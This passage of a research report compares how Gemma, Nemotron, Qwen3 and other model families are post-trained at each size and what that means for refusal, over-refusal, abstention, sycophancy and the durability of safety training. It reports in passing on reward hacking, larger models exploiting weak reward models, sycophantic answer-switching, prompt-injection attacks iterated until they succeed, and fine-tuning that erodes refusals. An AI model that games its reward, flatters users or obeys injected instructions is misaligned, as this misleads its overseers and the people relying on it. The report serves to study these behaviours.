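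These recipes use distillation to combine specialists, and it no longer distinguishes a family's small models from its large ones. That could make comparisons between sizes cleaner if each size learned from equivalent teachers, but the team doesn't say whether Plus and Flash shared theirs. Neither Omni report explains whether or how the text-only models of its generation were divided between the methods, so d can't be calculated for those models as it can for Qwen3.

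## Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 describe one recipe for every size

Gemma is Google's line of open models, smaller relatives of its commercial Gemini models. Gemma 3 comes in four sizes, with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a single post-training recipe of distillation from a larger teacher followed by reinforcement learning, and doesn't distinguish between the sizes. Gemma 3 doesn't have Qwen3's split between reinforcement learning and distillation.

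The flagship is therefore also distilled, from a teacher outside the family. If a safety score changes between Gemma 3's 12B and 27B models, a switch from distillation to reinforcement learning is not an obvious explanation, although it would be for a change between Qwen3's 14B and 32B.

### Distillation and reinforcement learning at all four sizes

Google doesn't name the teacher, describing it only as "a large IT teacher". IT means instruction-tuned, so the teacher had already been through post-training. It is probably a Gemini model, since Google designed Gemma 3 alongside Gemini and gave it Gemini 2.0's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). Two models' probabilities are easiest to compare when the models share a tokenizer.

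Google also doesn't say whether the students learned from the teacher's text or from their own, which is called on-policy distillation. Gemma 3 probably used on-policy distillation at least in part, because Google cites the paper that introduced GKD, an on-policy method, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) describes both kinds of distillation for the previous generation. The direction of the KL divergence in post-training is unknown.

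The reinforcement learning uses improved versions of three methods, BOND, WARM and WARP, but Google doesn't describe the improvements. Sampling n answers and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest gives better answers, and BOND trains the model to match that quality in a single try. WARM averages the weights of several reward models into one to make the reward more reliable. WARP averages the weights of several copies of the assistant after reinforcement learning.

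The rewards cover helpfulness, mathematics, coding, reasoning, instruction following and multilingual ability, and another discourages harmful output. They come from reward models trained on human feedback, from running the model's code, and from known answers to mathematics problems. Of these, only human feedback seems suited to judging harm, though Google doesn't say so. Google lists no reward against over-refusal or sycophancy. For Qwen3, the Qwen team mentions no reward against harm.

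### What a shared description leaves open

Google describes one recipe for every size, which makes a large confounder, different recipes for different sizes, much less likely. The amount of each kind of training could still vary with size, as could the mixture of prompts and the weights for the different rewards, because Google doesn't report these or the number of reinforcement learning steps.

BOND's effect on refusal rates could depend heavily on n, the number of answers from which the best is chosen, and Google doesn't disclose n. Suppose the reward model always prefers a refusal to a harmful request, and a large model starts out refusing half of these requests. With n = 4, the best answer is a refusal unless all four comply, so training pushes the refusal rate toward 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. A small model that starts at 20% moves toward 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. With n = 16, both would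 end up above 97%. The gap between the two sizes could therefore be 35 points or almost zero, depending on n.

The students may also differ in how closely they can follow the teacher, and they may not all have had the same one. Google trained a student with a small teacher and with a large one, and found that the student predicted text better with the small teacher in short training runs and with the large one in long runs. Google didn't measure how the student behaved. But the smaller Gemma 3 models had much shorter pretraining, so Google could have had a good reason to give them a different teacher.

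Qwen3's IFEval scores level off from 8B upward. Gemma 3's scores also level off, although its developer describes no difference in recipe between sizes. They are 80.2 at 1B, 90.2 at 4B, 88.9 at 12B and 90.4 at 27B. A ceiling on the test therefore explains Qwen3's scores at least as well as faithful copying of the teacher does.

### Pretraining tokens also rise with size

Google DeepMind pretrained the larger Gemma 3 models on more text. The 1B was trained on 2 trillion tokens, the 4B on 4 trillion, the 12B on 12 trillion and the 27B on 14 trillion. By contrast, all eight Qwen3 models were pretrained on the same amount of text.

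Across the four Gemma 3 models, size and token count are correlated at 0.98 on logarithmic scales, and a tenfold increase in size comes with roughly four times as many tokens. A regression on four models cannot separate two variables this closely correlated. Token count can replace the recipe in the bias formula used for Qwen3, with d ≈ 0.64. If a tenfold increase in tokens raised a score by 10 points and size had no effect, a chart would still show the score rising 6.4 points for every tenfold increase in size.

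The 12B and 27B are the best pair for comparison because the 27B is 2.25 times as large but was trained on only 17% more tokens. The 4B and 12B are a much worse pair because size and training tokens both triple between them. The 1B differs from the other sizes because it has no vision encoder (the component that processes images) and handles 32,000 tokens of context instead of 128,000.

Google also used distillation to pretrain all four models. At each position, it sampled 256 tokens from a vocabulary of about 262,000, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, and trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities for those tokens. The base models may therefore have picked up some of a teacher's behavior before post-training.

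Google DeepMind distilled Gemma 2's 2B and 9B models in pretraining but trained the 27B from scratch with ordinary next-token prediction. The number of training tokens also rose with size, from 2 trillion for the 2B to 8 trillion for the 9B and 13 trillion for the 27B. Gemma 2's flagship therefore differs from the smaller models in training method, much as Qwen3's does, but the difference arose before post-training.

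### Hedging, abstention and factuality

Google includes post-training examples that encourage a model to attribute claims to the text it was given, to hedge, and to refuse when it would otherwise hallucinate. Refusing here means declining a question the model can't answer, not a harmful request. Google says these examples improve factuality scores without lowering others, but gives no figures and doesn't say how many examples each size received.

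How much a model should hedge depends on what it knows. "I don't know" is an honest answer to an obscure question only if the model never learned the fact. If Google used the same examples for all four models, it would have trained the 1B model on confident answers to questions that only the larger models could answer. Google doesn't say whether it adjusted the examples to each model's knowledge.

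It does report scores by model size on two factuality benchmarks. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and FACTS Grounding checks whether answers stick to a document supplied with the request.

| | Gemma 3 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens (trillions) | 2 | 4 | 12 | 14 |
| SimpleQA | 2.2 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 10.0 |
| FACTS Grounding | 36.4 | 70.1 | 75.8 | 74.9 |

SimpleQA scores rise with each increase in model size. FACTS Grounding scores jump between 1B and 4B and then level off, with the 27B scoring slightly below the 12B.

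Neither score alone measures honesty. The 27B model got 10.0% on SimpleQA, and it would have scored the same whether it stated falsehoods on the other 90% or admitted ignorance on all of them. FACTS Grounding is closer to a hallucination test, but it covers only claims about a supplied document, so a model can do well by following the document faithfully, whatever it believes. Unlike MASK, neither test establishes what the model believes.

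A comparison with Gemma 2 suggests that training can substitute for size much more easily in grounding than in knowledge. Gemma 3's 4B answers fewer questions from memory than Gemma 2's 27B (4.0 against 9.2 on SimpleQA) but sticks to documents better (70.1 against 62.4 on FACTS Grounding), although the older model is almost seven times its size. Gemma 3's 27B scored 12.5 points higher than Gemma 2's on FACTS Grounding but only 0.8 higher on SimpleQA. Some of the grounding gain may come from Gemma 3's longer context, since Gemma 2 could handle only about 8,000 tokens.

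An independent test provides the missing abstention rates. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated factual questions from Wikipedia passages and had a judge model sort each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Gemma 3 abstained on 1.2% of the questions at 1B, 0.6% at 4B, 0.7% at 12B and 0.8% at 27B. When the models answered, the 1B was right 45.7% of the time and the 27B 85.5%. The 1B therefore hardly ever abstained, even though it answered more than half of the questions incorrectly.

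The hedging examples did not make the 1B abstain more often, even though it has less knowledge. One would expect this if every size had learned when to answer from the same examples or the same teacher, although a small model might be overconfident without either. Small size alone doesn't make abstention this rare, since Qwen3.5-4B abstained on 10.1% of the same questions. The test counts a hedged guess as an attempt, so it would not detect doubt that a model expressed before answering wrongly.

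### Google's own safety results

For Gemma 3, Google DeepMind had human raters label answers to a large number of synthetic adversarial prompts. It describes the rate of policy violations as low for the whole family, but gives no number and no breakdown by size. It also pools the results across sizes for its tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge. It does report memorization, a privacy concern, by size, and finds that the 1B model memorized less of its training text than the other three, which were about equal.

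Google says that a thorough evaluation of a more capable model often gives enough assurance about less capable ones. This is reasonable for dangerous knowledge, because small models usually have less of it. The reasoning is weaker when applied to refusal, since a small model could easily be worse at recognizing a harmful request.

Google DeepMind published more results for Gemma 2. Human raters compared each model's answers to safety prompts with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. With ties counted as half a win, the 2B model won 57.5% of the comparisons, the 9B 57.8% and the 27B 55.0%. These win rates show little sign of a trend with size, even though only the 27B was pretrained without a teacher. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, rose with size, from 43.7 for the 2B to 50.3 for the 9B and 51.6 for the 27B.

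### How far the Gemma 3 recipe carries over to Gemma 4

Gemma 4's recipe is harder to reconstruct. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), published in July, describes pretraining and post-training as similar to Gemma 3's. The main post-training difference it gives is a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The passage about hedging and refusals is almost unchanged.

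Google doesn't mention distillation, a teacher, rewards or token counts for Gemma 4. The "similar" approach probably still includes distillation, since that was Gemma 3's central technique, used in both pretraining and post-training. But the wording doesn't establish that every size had a teacher, that the teacher was the same, or that the balance between distillation and reinforcement learning stayed the same.

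Gemma 4's thinking mode adds to this uncertainty. Qwen3's recipes differed in how the models learned to reason. Google could have done something similar for Gemma 4 or trained every size the same way. It doesn't describe any difference between sizes or say where the reasoning examples came from.

Gemma 4 is also less uniform in architecture, which complicates comparisons even if the post-training was identical:

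- The two smallest models, E2B and E4B, have 2.3 and 4.5 billion "effective" parameters but about 5 and 8 billion in total, so their position on a size axis depends on the definition.
- The 12B takes in images and sound without separate encoders, unlike the other sizes.
- The 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model that activates 3.8 billion parameters at a time, while the 31B is dense.
- Only E2B, E4B and the 12B had audio in their pretraining data.

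Google DeepMind again pools its safety results for Gemma 4. It reports minimal policy violations "across all model sizes", a large improvement over Gemma 3, and few unjustified refusals, but gives no rates. It doesn't report SimpleQA or FACTS Grounding scores for these models, so the factuality trends can't be extended to them.

### Independent tests of refusal

Deniz and colleagues also tested refusal in all four Gemma 3 models and two Gemma 4 models. They generated 1,768 harmful prompts, some based on documented incidents involving AI and others reworded from existing prompts. A judge model labeled each answer as safe or unsafe. They tested for over-refusal with a separate set of harmless requests whose wording sounds dangerous.

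| Share of answers (%) | Gemma 3 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, to harmful prompts | 93.8 | 91.4 | 84.4 | 85.5 | 81.4 | 80.0 |
| Compliant, to harmless prompts | 96.3 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 98.5 | 98.0 |
| Correct or abstaining, to factual questions | 46.4 | 74.2 | 82.7 | 85.6 | 86.5 | 89.1 |

Larger Gemma 3 models were less safe in this test. Most of the drop in safety falls between 4B and 12B, where model size and the number of pretraining tokens both triple, so the data can't show which is responsible. The 12B and 27B models had similar amounts of pretraining and differ by 1.1 points, which could easily be chance with this many prompts. They are also nearly level on over-refusal, while the 27B does somewhat better on factual questions.

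Deniz and colleagues attribute the decline to the larger model's tendency, found in a separate set of attacks, to open with an ethical warning and then provide the harmful content in full. The 1B may also be less safe than it looks, because the judge counts any harmless answer as safe, including a failed attempt to help. The 1B is slightly more cautious in general, since it refused 3.7% of the harmless requests and the others refused at most 0.4%, but that difference is much smaller than the gap in safety.

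The four models scored between 92.2% (27B) and 93.3% (1B) on a fixed set of older tests. Deniz and colleagues conclude that such tests hide the decline because most models already score close to the maximum. The older score also averages refusal tests with tests for harmful language in the output, and these two groups of tests tended to rank the study's 24 models in opposite ways.

The new figures, however, are seriously inconsistent with others in the same paper. The main results rate Gemma 3 27B 85.5% safe, but a table comparing two judge models lists it at 13.5% under the same main judge. GPT-4o also drops from 68.0% to 42.0%, and Gemma 4 31B from 80.0% to 65.3%. A stricter standard can't fully explain this, because Gemma 3 27B scores above Gemma 4 31B in the main results but far below it in the judge comparison.

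Other evidence about the two generations agrees better with the judge comparison. Google reports that Gemma 4 is safer than Gemma 3. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), the success rate of automated attacks rose by 14.7 points from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 and fell by 21.3 points from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, although the study's two judge models agreed only weakly on which answers were harmful. If the 27B's true score is closer to 13.5%, the decline with size could be much steeper than in the main results. But the judge comparison leaves out the three smaller Gemma 3 models, whose scores might also drop. The decline is therefore not yet a reliable estimate of how size affects refusal, and the test is worth running again.

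### Sycophancy across the Gemma 3 sizes

Google reports no sycophancy scores for Gemma 3 or Gemma 4. In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) tested 56 models from six families, including Gemma 3. They gave each model factual questions with two options, kept the ones it answered correctly, and then added pressure toward the wrong option, such as an expert's endorsement. For each model, they measured how often it switched to the wrong option under the most damaging kind of pressure, and they compared base models with instruction-tuned models of the same size.

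The instruction-tuned model held its answers better in 17 of 23 pairs across the families. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the other was Qwen3-14B, so any harm from Gemma 3's post-training was confined to its smallest models. The effect of post-training switched once from harmful to helpful as size increased in Gemma 2, but moved up and down between sizes in Gemma 3. Post-training can thus affect sycophancy differently at each size even when the developer describes only one recipe. The variation could come from size itself or from differences in training that Google hasn't described.

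## How NVIDIA's Nemotron families trained each size

Two families of NVIDIA's open Nemotron models show how quickly the link between size and training recipe can change. In Llama-Nemotron (2025), only the largest model went through large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, a split similar to Qwen3's. In Nemotron 3, released between late 2025 and June 2026, all three sizes went through large-scale reinforcement learning, and the flagship then also went through on-policy distillation.

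### Llama-Nemotron: reasoning RL for the largest model only

Llama-Nemotron comes in three sizes: Nano (8 billion parameters), Super (49 billion) and Ultra (253 billion). NVIDIA reports in *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) that it built all three from existing models. It shrank Meta's Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct to make Super and Llama 3.1-405B-Instruct to make Ultra, replacing parts of each network with parts that imitate the originals but need less computation. Meta had already trained both Llama models as assistants, so Super and Ultra may have inherited some of their refusal behavior from that training.

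NVIDIA then used supervised fine-tuning to train all three sizes on text from other developers' models, which is off-policy distillation. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, generated the examples with visible reasoning, and Qwen and Llama models generated most of the examples without it. Of the 33 million examples, 97% are mathematics or code, and only 31,426 (0.1%) concern safety.

All three sizes share this stage, but NVIDIA used the data differently for each. It trained Nano on the mathematics, code and science reasoning for four passes before introducing any chat or safety examples. It trained Super on the full data for one pass because it was short of time and computing power, although smaller runs had suggested that three or four passes would work better. Ultra's training became unstable after the first pass, and NVIDIA had to restart it.

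Only Ultra had reinforcement learning for reasoning, which took about 140,000 GPU hours. Training rewarded correct answers, as judged by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and reasoning in the right format. NVIDIA argues that distillation limits a student to roughly its teacher's level, which wastes potential when the student has the stronger base model. Reinforcement learning lets the student explore solutions that its teacher would not have written. NVIDIA left smaller models out of this stage because reinforcement learning gave them worse results than distillation in preliminary experiments, and because computing was limited.

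Scores on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, fit this argument. Ultra scored 66.4 after supervised fine-tuning, below DeepSeek-R1's 71.5, and the finished model scored 76.0. The finished model had also been through two shorter stages, so reasoning RL may not account for the whole gain. But the argument is about solving problems, and a developer has much less reason to want a student to surpass its teacher at refusing requests if the teacher already refuses the right ones.

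Super and Ultra next had a short run of reinforcement learning on following instructions, with an automatic checker as the source of reward. Nano did not. All three sizes also had preference training, which makes answers that a reward model or a set of rankings favors more likely, but the details varied:

- Super had two rounds of 500 steps each, using new answers that it wrote during training.
- Ultra had 30 steps with a different algorithm.
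- Nano had two rounds of up to 400 steps on fixed sets of answers, aimed at switching reasoning on and off and at following instructions.

These differences are large enough to affect a size trend. Preference training raised Super's score on Arena-Hard, which tests agreement with human preferences, from 69.1 to 88.1. The finished Super scored 88.3, while Ultra, at five times its size, scored 87.0. The larger size appears to bring no benefit, but Super's longer preference training could be hiding one. A comparison of sycophancy would have the same problem, since preference training is probably the stage most likely to affect it.

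The bias formula used for Qwen3 gives d ≈ 0.66 for reasoning RL in the Llama-Nemotron family. If that stage added 10 points to some behavior and size had no effect, a line through the three models would rise by 6.6 points for every tenfold increase in size, compared with 4.1 points for Qwen3's six dense models. A researcher can leave out the Qwen3 models that had full RL and still have several sizes trained with one recipe, but no two Llama-Nemotron sizes had the same recipe. NVIDIA reports no safety scores for any of the three models.

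### Nemotron 3: reinforcement learning at every size

Nemotron 3 also has a Nano, a Super and an Ultra, but these are new models that NVIDIA pretrained itself. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), a white paper on the whole family, describes one approach to post-training, in which every size undergoes reinforcement learning in many environments. An environment is a kind of task together with a way of scoring attempts at it. NVIDIA had previously trained on different tasks in separate stages, but found that training on all of them at once was more stable and less prone to reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring).

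Only Nano was out when the white paper appeared. NVIDIA's later reports on the individual sizes reveal more variation.

Nano has 32 billion parameters and activates about 3 billion per token. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), its post-training started with supervised fine-tuning on text from outside teacher models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-R1 and several Qwen3 models. NVIDIA then trained it with multi-environment reinforcement learning (RL), followed by RL from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on human preferences scores the answers. It finished with a second round of multi-environment RL.

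Super has 121 billion parameters and activates 12 billion of them. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes the same general recipe with more emphasis on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Super trained in 21 environments at once but had a separate stage for software engineering before RLHF.

Ultra, the flagship, has 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA trained the model with supervised fine-tuning and multi-environment RL, then distilled specialist teachers into it in two rounds.

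The white paper's statement that RL was used at every size is true, but it doesn't show that the flagship's recipe ends in distillation while the smaller models' recipes end in RL. This is a reason for some caution about Gemma 3, because Google also describes one recipe for a whole family, and there is no separate report on each size to check that description against.

NVIDIA also became more positive about reinforcement learning for small models. In every area tested, a version of Nano trained with about three passes over the supervised data and then multi-environment RL matched or beat a version with about five passes and no RL. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier finding that small models do better with distillation, because the new Nano has four times as many parameters as the old one. NVIDIA also compared RL only with more passes over the same off-policy data, not with on-policy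 distillation, which clearly beat RL in the Qwen team's 8B experiment.

The first stage of Super's supervised training weights every token equally, so a 20,000-token solution has 100 times the influence of a 200-token refusal. The second stage weights every conversation equally, so the refusal counts as much as the solution. NVIDIA added the second stage because the model had become worse at giving short answers to long inputs. It describes no such stage for Nano, so Super may have learned more than Nano from each short refusal.

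Pretraining also differs by size, though in a different way from Gemma 3. NVIDIA pretrained Nano and Super on 25 trillion tokens each, but Ultra on only 20 trillion, because Ultra's training became unstable at around 16 trillion and NVIDIA decided to finish early.

### Safety data in Nemotron 3

NVIDIA describes Nano's safety training in more detail than the Qwen team or Google does for its own models. For supervised fine-tuning, it collected harmful prompts, including jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals), and balanced them with safe ones. The example answers use several styles of refusal. Answers to prompts about self-harm, for instance, refer the user to a suicide prevention helpline. NVIDIA filtered the results with a safety classifier.

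For RLHF, NVIDIA built pairs of answers that address both kinds of mistake:

- For a harmful prompt, the preferred answer is a safe one and the rejected answer contains harmful content.
- For a harmless prompt, the preferred answer is helpful and the rejected answer is an unnecessary refusal.

Five open models wrote the candidate answers. NVIDIA used the pairs to train the reward model and then ran RLHF on the same prompts, which directly discouraged Nano from over-refusal as well as harmful compliance. Neither Qwen3's nor Gemma 3's published recipe mentions a reward against over-refusal. But Nano's results table includes no refusal test, so it doesn't show how well NVIDIA's approach worked.

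A side experiment on Nano shows that brief training can change a related behavior. Nano sometimes tried to call a tool when it had none. NVIDIA calls this tool hallucination, which is narrower than stating false claims as fact. Fifty steps of preference training cut the rate on GPQA questions from 8.33% to 0.7% and raised accuracy by about 4 points. NVIDIA left this step out of the released model because reinforcement learning had achieved similar results.

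Super's supervised data includes 45,000 safety examples. Each contains written reasoning about safety guidelines, then an answer that follows a policy chosen for the prompt. For Ultra, NVIDIA kept these examples and added translations into German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Italian and Chinese, for a total of about 135,000. It translated each one back into English and dropped those whose meaning had changed too much. Because NVIDIA made the translations for Ultra, researchers comparing the two models' refusals in Japanese could easily mistake the effect of this extra data for an effect of size.

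### More than ten teachers for one student

NVIDIA turned to distillation for Ultra because multi-environment RL had become harder to scale. As the number of environments grew, each one supplied fewer examples to any batch, which weakened the training signal for each skill. So the company trained more than ten specialists and combined them in one model, using a method called multi-teacher on-policy distillation:

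1. The student is Ultra as it stood after multi-environment RL.
2. NVIDIA trains the specialists separately, each with its own data and rewards. Their subjects include software engineering, office work, web search, science, chat and factuality.
3. The student answers prompts from every subject and learns from each subject's specialist by on-policy distillation.
4. NVIDIA trains new specialists from the improved student and repeats the distillation once.

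Using the earlier notation, with Tᵢ for the specialist in subject i and S for the student, training maximizes

Σᵢ λᵢ · E[ Σₜ ( ln Tᵢ(yₜ) − ln S(yₜ) ) ]

Here yₜ is the token the student wrote at position t, E is the average over the student's answers in that subject, and λᵢ is the subject's weight. This is a lighter form of reverse KL that scores only the token the student picked. NVIDIA also tried comparing probabilities over the whole vocabulary or the few most likely tokens. Neither worked better, and both did worse on some agentic tests.

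The specialist teachers whose starting points NVIDIA describes are all versions of Ultra, so they were the same size as the student. Additional training made them stronger than the student in their subjects.

Students had difficulty learning from teachers whose training histories were very different from their own, which fits Li and colleagues' finding about compatible thinking patterns. To address this, NVIDIA added a brief warm-up of supervised training on data like the teacher's. On GDPval, a test of professional office tasks, the student initially scored 28.9 and its teacher scored 49.5. Distillation alone raised the student's score to 35.3, while a warm-up followed by distillation raised it to 46.7.

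None of the specialists NVIDIA describes was trained mainly to refuse harmful requests from users. The agentic safety specialist learned to finish the user's task while ignoring prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in something the model reads, such as a support ticket. To create hard examples, NVIDIA had Nemotron 3 Super rewrite each attack until it worked on Nemotron 3 Nano.

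For areas without a specialist, the teacher was Ultra's own checkpoint from before distillation. If harmful requests were one of those areas, distillation would mostly have kept Ultra's refusals as they were after RL. The chat specialist could still have changed them, because it had been through several rounds of RLHF.

The chat specialist also matters for sycophancy. Ultra's multi-environment RL included some chat, but much of its preference training seems to have come through this teacher. Nano and Super had RLHF directly. Qwen3 did the opposite and gave direct preference training to its two large models. NVIDIA built Nano's reward model from a Qwen3 model, but it built the one for Ultra's chat specialist from Ultra itself because it had found that larger models were increasingly good at exploiting a smaller reward model's weaknesses.

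### How distillation changed Ultra's hallucination score

NVIDIA reports scores for Ultra after each stage. The teacher in each row is the relevant specialist.

| Test | Supervised training | Multi-environment RL | First distillation | Second distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniScience non-hallucination | 4.8 | 46.3 | 77.9 | 78.7 | 87.0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 62.3 | 78.4 | 80.0 | 81.7 | 83.0 |
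| BrowseComp (web search) | 14.3 | 31.0 | 41.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 19.7 | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

The non-hallucination score rose by 74 points with no change in model size, and 32 of those points came during distillation. The factuality specialist had been trained to abstain when uncertain, and the student learned most of that behavior. This is strong evidence that distillation can transfer a behavior closely related to honesty, at least between models of the same size.

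A model could do very well on this test by abstaining on every question. NVIDIA adjusted the reward for abstaining during training to balance hallucination against accuracy. But its stage-by-stage results don't include accuracy on the same questions, so they don't show how many correct answers Ultra lost by abstaining.

Distillation closed 80% of the gap between the student and its teacher on non-hallucination, but only 17% on Humanity's Last Exam. NVIDIA's explanation is that on-policy distillation works best when the student can already produce the desired behavior and only needs to choose it more often. The student can already abstain, but solving a harder problem may require reasoning that it almost never writes. Writing a refusal is probably closer to abstaining, although judging which requests to refuse may not be.

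A gain this large could easily distort a size trend. For the three Nemotron 3 models, d is about 0.82 whether size means total or activated parameters. If all three would score 46.3 on non-hallucination without distillation, and Ultra's two rounds raised its score to 78.7, a line through the three scores would rise by 27 points for every tenfold increase in size, even though size had no effect. The bias in this example comes from distilling the largest model rather than the smaller ones.

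*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five separate reinforcement learning runs on a newer Super, each training a small set of added weights. Modified versions like these share a base model and are nearly the same size, but their training recipes differ, so a comparison across sizes should specify exactly which version it tested.

### Distilled flagships from other developers

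Three other developers also used distillation in their large models in 2026. DeepSeek-V4 comes in two sizes, Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and Flash with 284 billion. DeepSeek trains separate specialists with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then combines them in one model through on-policy distillation. This distillation compares probabilities across the full vocabulary, an approach NVIDIA tried and rejected for Ultra.

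The electronics company Xiaomi used multi-teacher on-policy distillation before NVIDIA did, and NVIDIA cites its work. Xiaomi's model, MiMo-V2-Flash, has 309 billion parameters and activates 15 billion of them. Its teachers are models that Xiaomi trained for particular subjects, largely with reinforcement learning.

GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai, instead uses distillation to restore skills lost during its own training. The model goes through reinforcement learning for reasoning, then for agentic tasks, then for general use, and each stage can weaken what it learned before. In a final round of on-policy distillation, checkpoints from the earlier stages act as teachers.

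By 2026, distilled models were no longer always small, and a teacher no longer had to be larger than its student. Labels such as "distilled" or "full RL" are too coarse for comparing model sizes. The choice of teacher, what it had been trained to do and which prompts the student trained on matter more.

Mistral's Ministral 3, a family of models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, shows why the timing of distillation also matters. Mistral made the 14B by pruning (removing parts of) its 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1, then training the result to match the original's probabilities. It repeated the process to get the 8B and the 3B. This produced base models, which Mistral then post-trained separately. The instruct versions had supervised fine-tuning, with the larger Mistral Medium 3 as the teacher, followed by preference training. The reasoning versions also had reinforcement learning.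 We therefore can't tell from the pruning and pretraining distillation how a finished model learned to refuse.

| Developer and model | Parameters (activated) | Teachers in post-training | RL or preference training | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, Llama-Nemotron Nano | 8B | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen and Llama models | Preference training on fixed answers | Safety scores |
| NVIDIA, Llama-Nemotron Super | 49B | Same as Nano | Instruction following, preferences | Safety scores |
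| NVIDIA, Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 253B | Same as Nano | Reasoning, instruction following, preferences | Safety scores |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 Nano and Super | 32B (3B) and 121B (12B) | Several outside models | Many environments, RLHF; software engineering for Super | Refusal scores for Nano |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550B (55B) | Outside models, then over ten specialists | Many environments; further RL for the specialists | Weight of each specialist |
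| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Flash | 1.6T (49B) and 284B (13B) | Specialists | RL for the specialists | Post-training prompts |
| Xiaomi, MiMo-V2-Flash | 309B (15B) | Specialists | RL for the specialists | Post-training prompts |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | 744B (40B) | Its own earlier checkpoints | Reasoning, agentic tasks, general use | Post-training prompts |
| Mistral, Ministral 3 | 3B, 8B and 14B | Mistral Medium 3 | Preferences; also RL for the reasoning versions | Post-training prompts |

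## What distilled students inherit of their teachers' refusals

Published recipes for distilling a small model from a well-behaved large one don't show whether the student will refuse as its teacher does, but several research groups have distilled refusals on purpose and tested the results. Some of their students scored about as well as their teachers on refusal tests, then lost much of that safety after a little further training on harmless data. Others gained or lost refusals that nobody had meant to change.

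### Equal refusal scores, unequal durability

Fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals, even when the new training data is harmless. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether distillation can produce refusals that survive fine-tuning.

Their teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, acquired its safety during pretraining. Its developers rewrote moderately unsafe web pages as safe text with more context, and turned the worst pages into conversations with refusals and educational articles. The first student, SmolLM2-1.7B, is the teacher's same-sized counterpart with ordinary pretraining.

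Shang and colleagues compared five models that had the same safety post-training. Three were also trained by distillation. They measured each model's attack success, the share of harmful requests that it answers harmfully, averaged over four tests. They then fine-tuned each model with one pass through GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and measured attack success again.

| Model | Teacher | Attack success before fine-tuning (%) | After (%) | General accuracy (%) |
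|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM-1.7B | None | 0.16 | 0.80 | 27.4 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | None | 2.58 | 14.16 | 48.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, on-policy distillation | Made safe in post-training | 1.78 | 15.82 | 48.1 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, off-policy distillation | Made safe in pretraining | 0.31 | 15.47 | 46.5 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, on-policy distillation | Made safe in pretraining | 0.16 | 5.16 | 48.2 |

The students' scores before fine-tuning did not show which of them would stay safe afterwards. The off-policy student, at 0.31%, looked almost as safe as SafeLM. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, it complied with about 15% of harmful requests, as did the student whose teacher had become safe only in post-training. Both rates were slightly higher than that of the SmolLM2 model that had no distillation, although differences of one or two points probably mean little here.

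Models with equal refusal scores can differ in how well their refusals survive further training. This matters for open models because users often fine-tune them. A distilled 8B model and a 32B model trained with full reinforcement learning might refuse the same share of harmful requests on release, and a chart would show no trend, even if one of them lost most of its refusals after a day of fine-tuning on harmless data. Measuring refusal again after a standard round of fine-tuning would reveal this with little extra work.

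The two on-policy students differ only in their teachers, so the gap between 15.8% and 5.2% is good evidence that the teacher matters. The comparison between on-policy and off-policy distillation is harder to interpret because Shang and colleagues used reverse KL for the first and forward KL for the second. Either difference could explain why the off-policy student did so much worse.

Shang and colleagues credit the on-policy training. In continuations of harmful prompts, they looked at the points where the original SmolLM2 would write a harmful word. On-policy distillation lowered the probability of those words nearly as much as safety pretraining did, while safety post-training hardly changed it. A model with only post-training may therefore have learned to start with a refusal but still be just as likely to continue a harmful answer it has begun.

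The researchers also taught two larger students from another family, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B. After fine-tuning, the distilled 3B had an attack success rate of 11.6%, compared with 18.7% for the same model with only safety post-training. For the 8B, the rates were 11.9% and 16.7%. The benefit was smaller than for SmolLM2, perhaps because Llama models tokenize text differently from SafeLM. The method must therefore match up stretches of text before comparing probabilities. With a cruder way of matching, the 3B's attack success rate was 23.6%, worse than with no distillation.

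Even the best student inherited only part of its teacher's durability. When harmful examples made up 10% of the fine-tuning data, the student's lead over ordinary safety post-training shrank to about 6 points (51.0% versus 57.4%, on a different set of harmful questions). At 20%, the lead was gone, while SafeLM itself stayed at 23.2%.

These experiments don't test strong-to-weak distillation, because the teacher was no larger than any of its students and much worse at general tasks. The student most like a small Qwen3 model is probably the one whose teacher became safe in post-training, since the Qwen team describes no safety pretraining like SafeLM's. That student's refusals were no more durable than those of a model without a teacher. But a far larger teacher might do better or worse, and Shang and colleagues had only one safety-pretrained model to work with.
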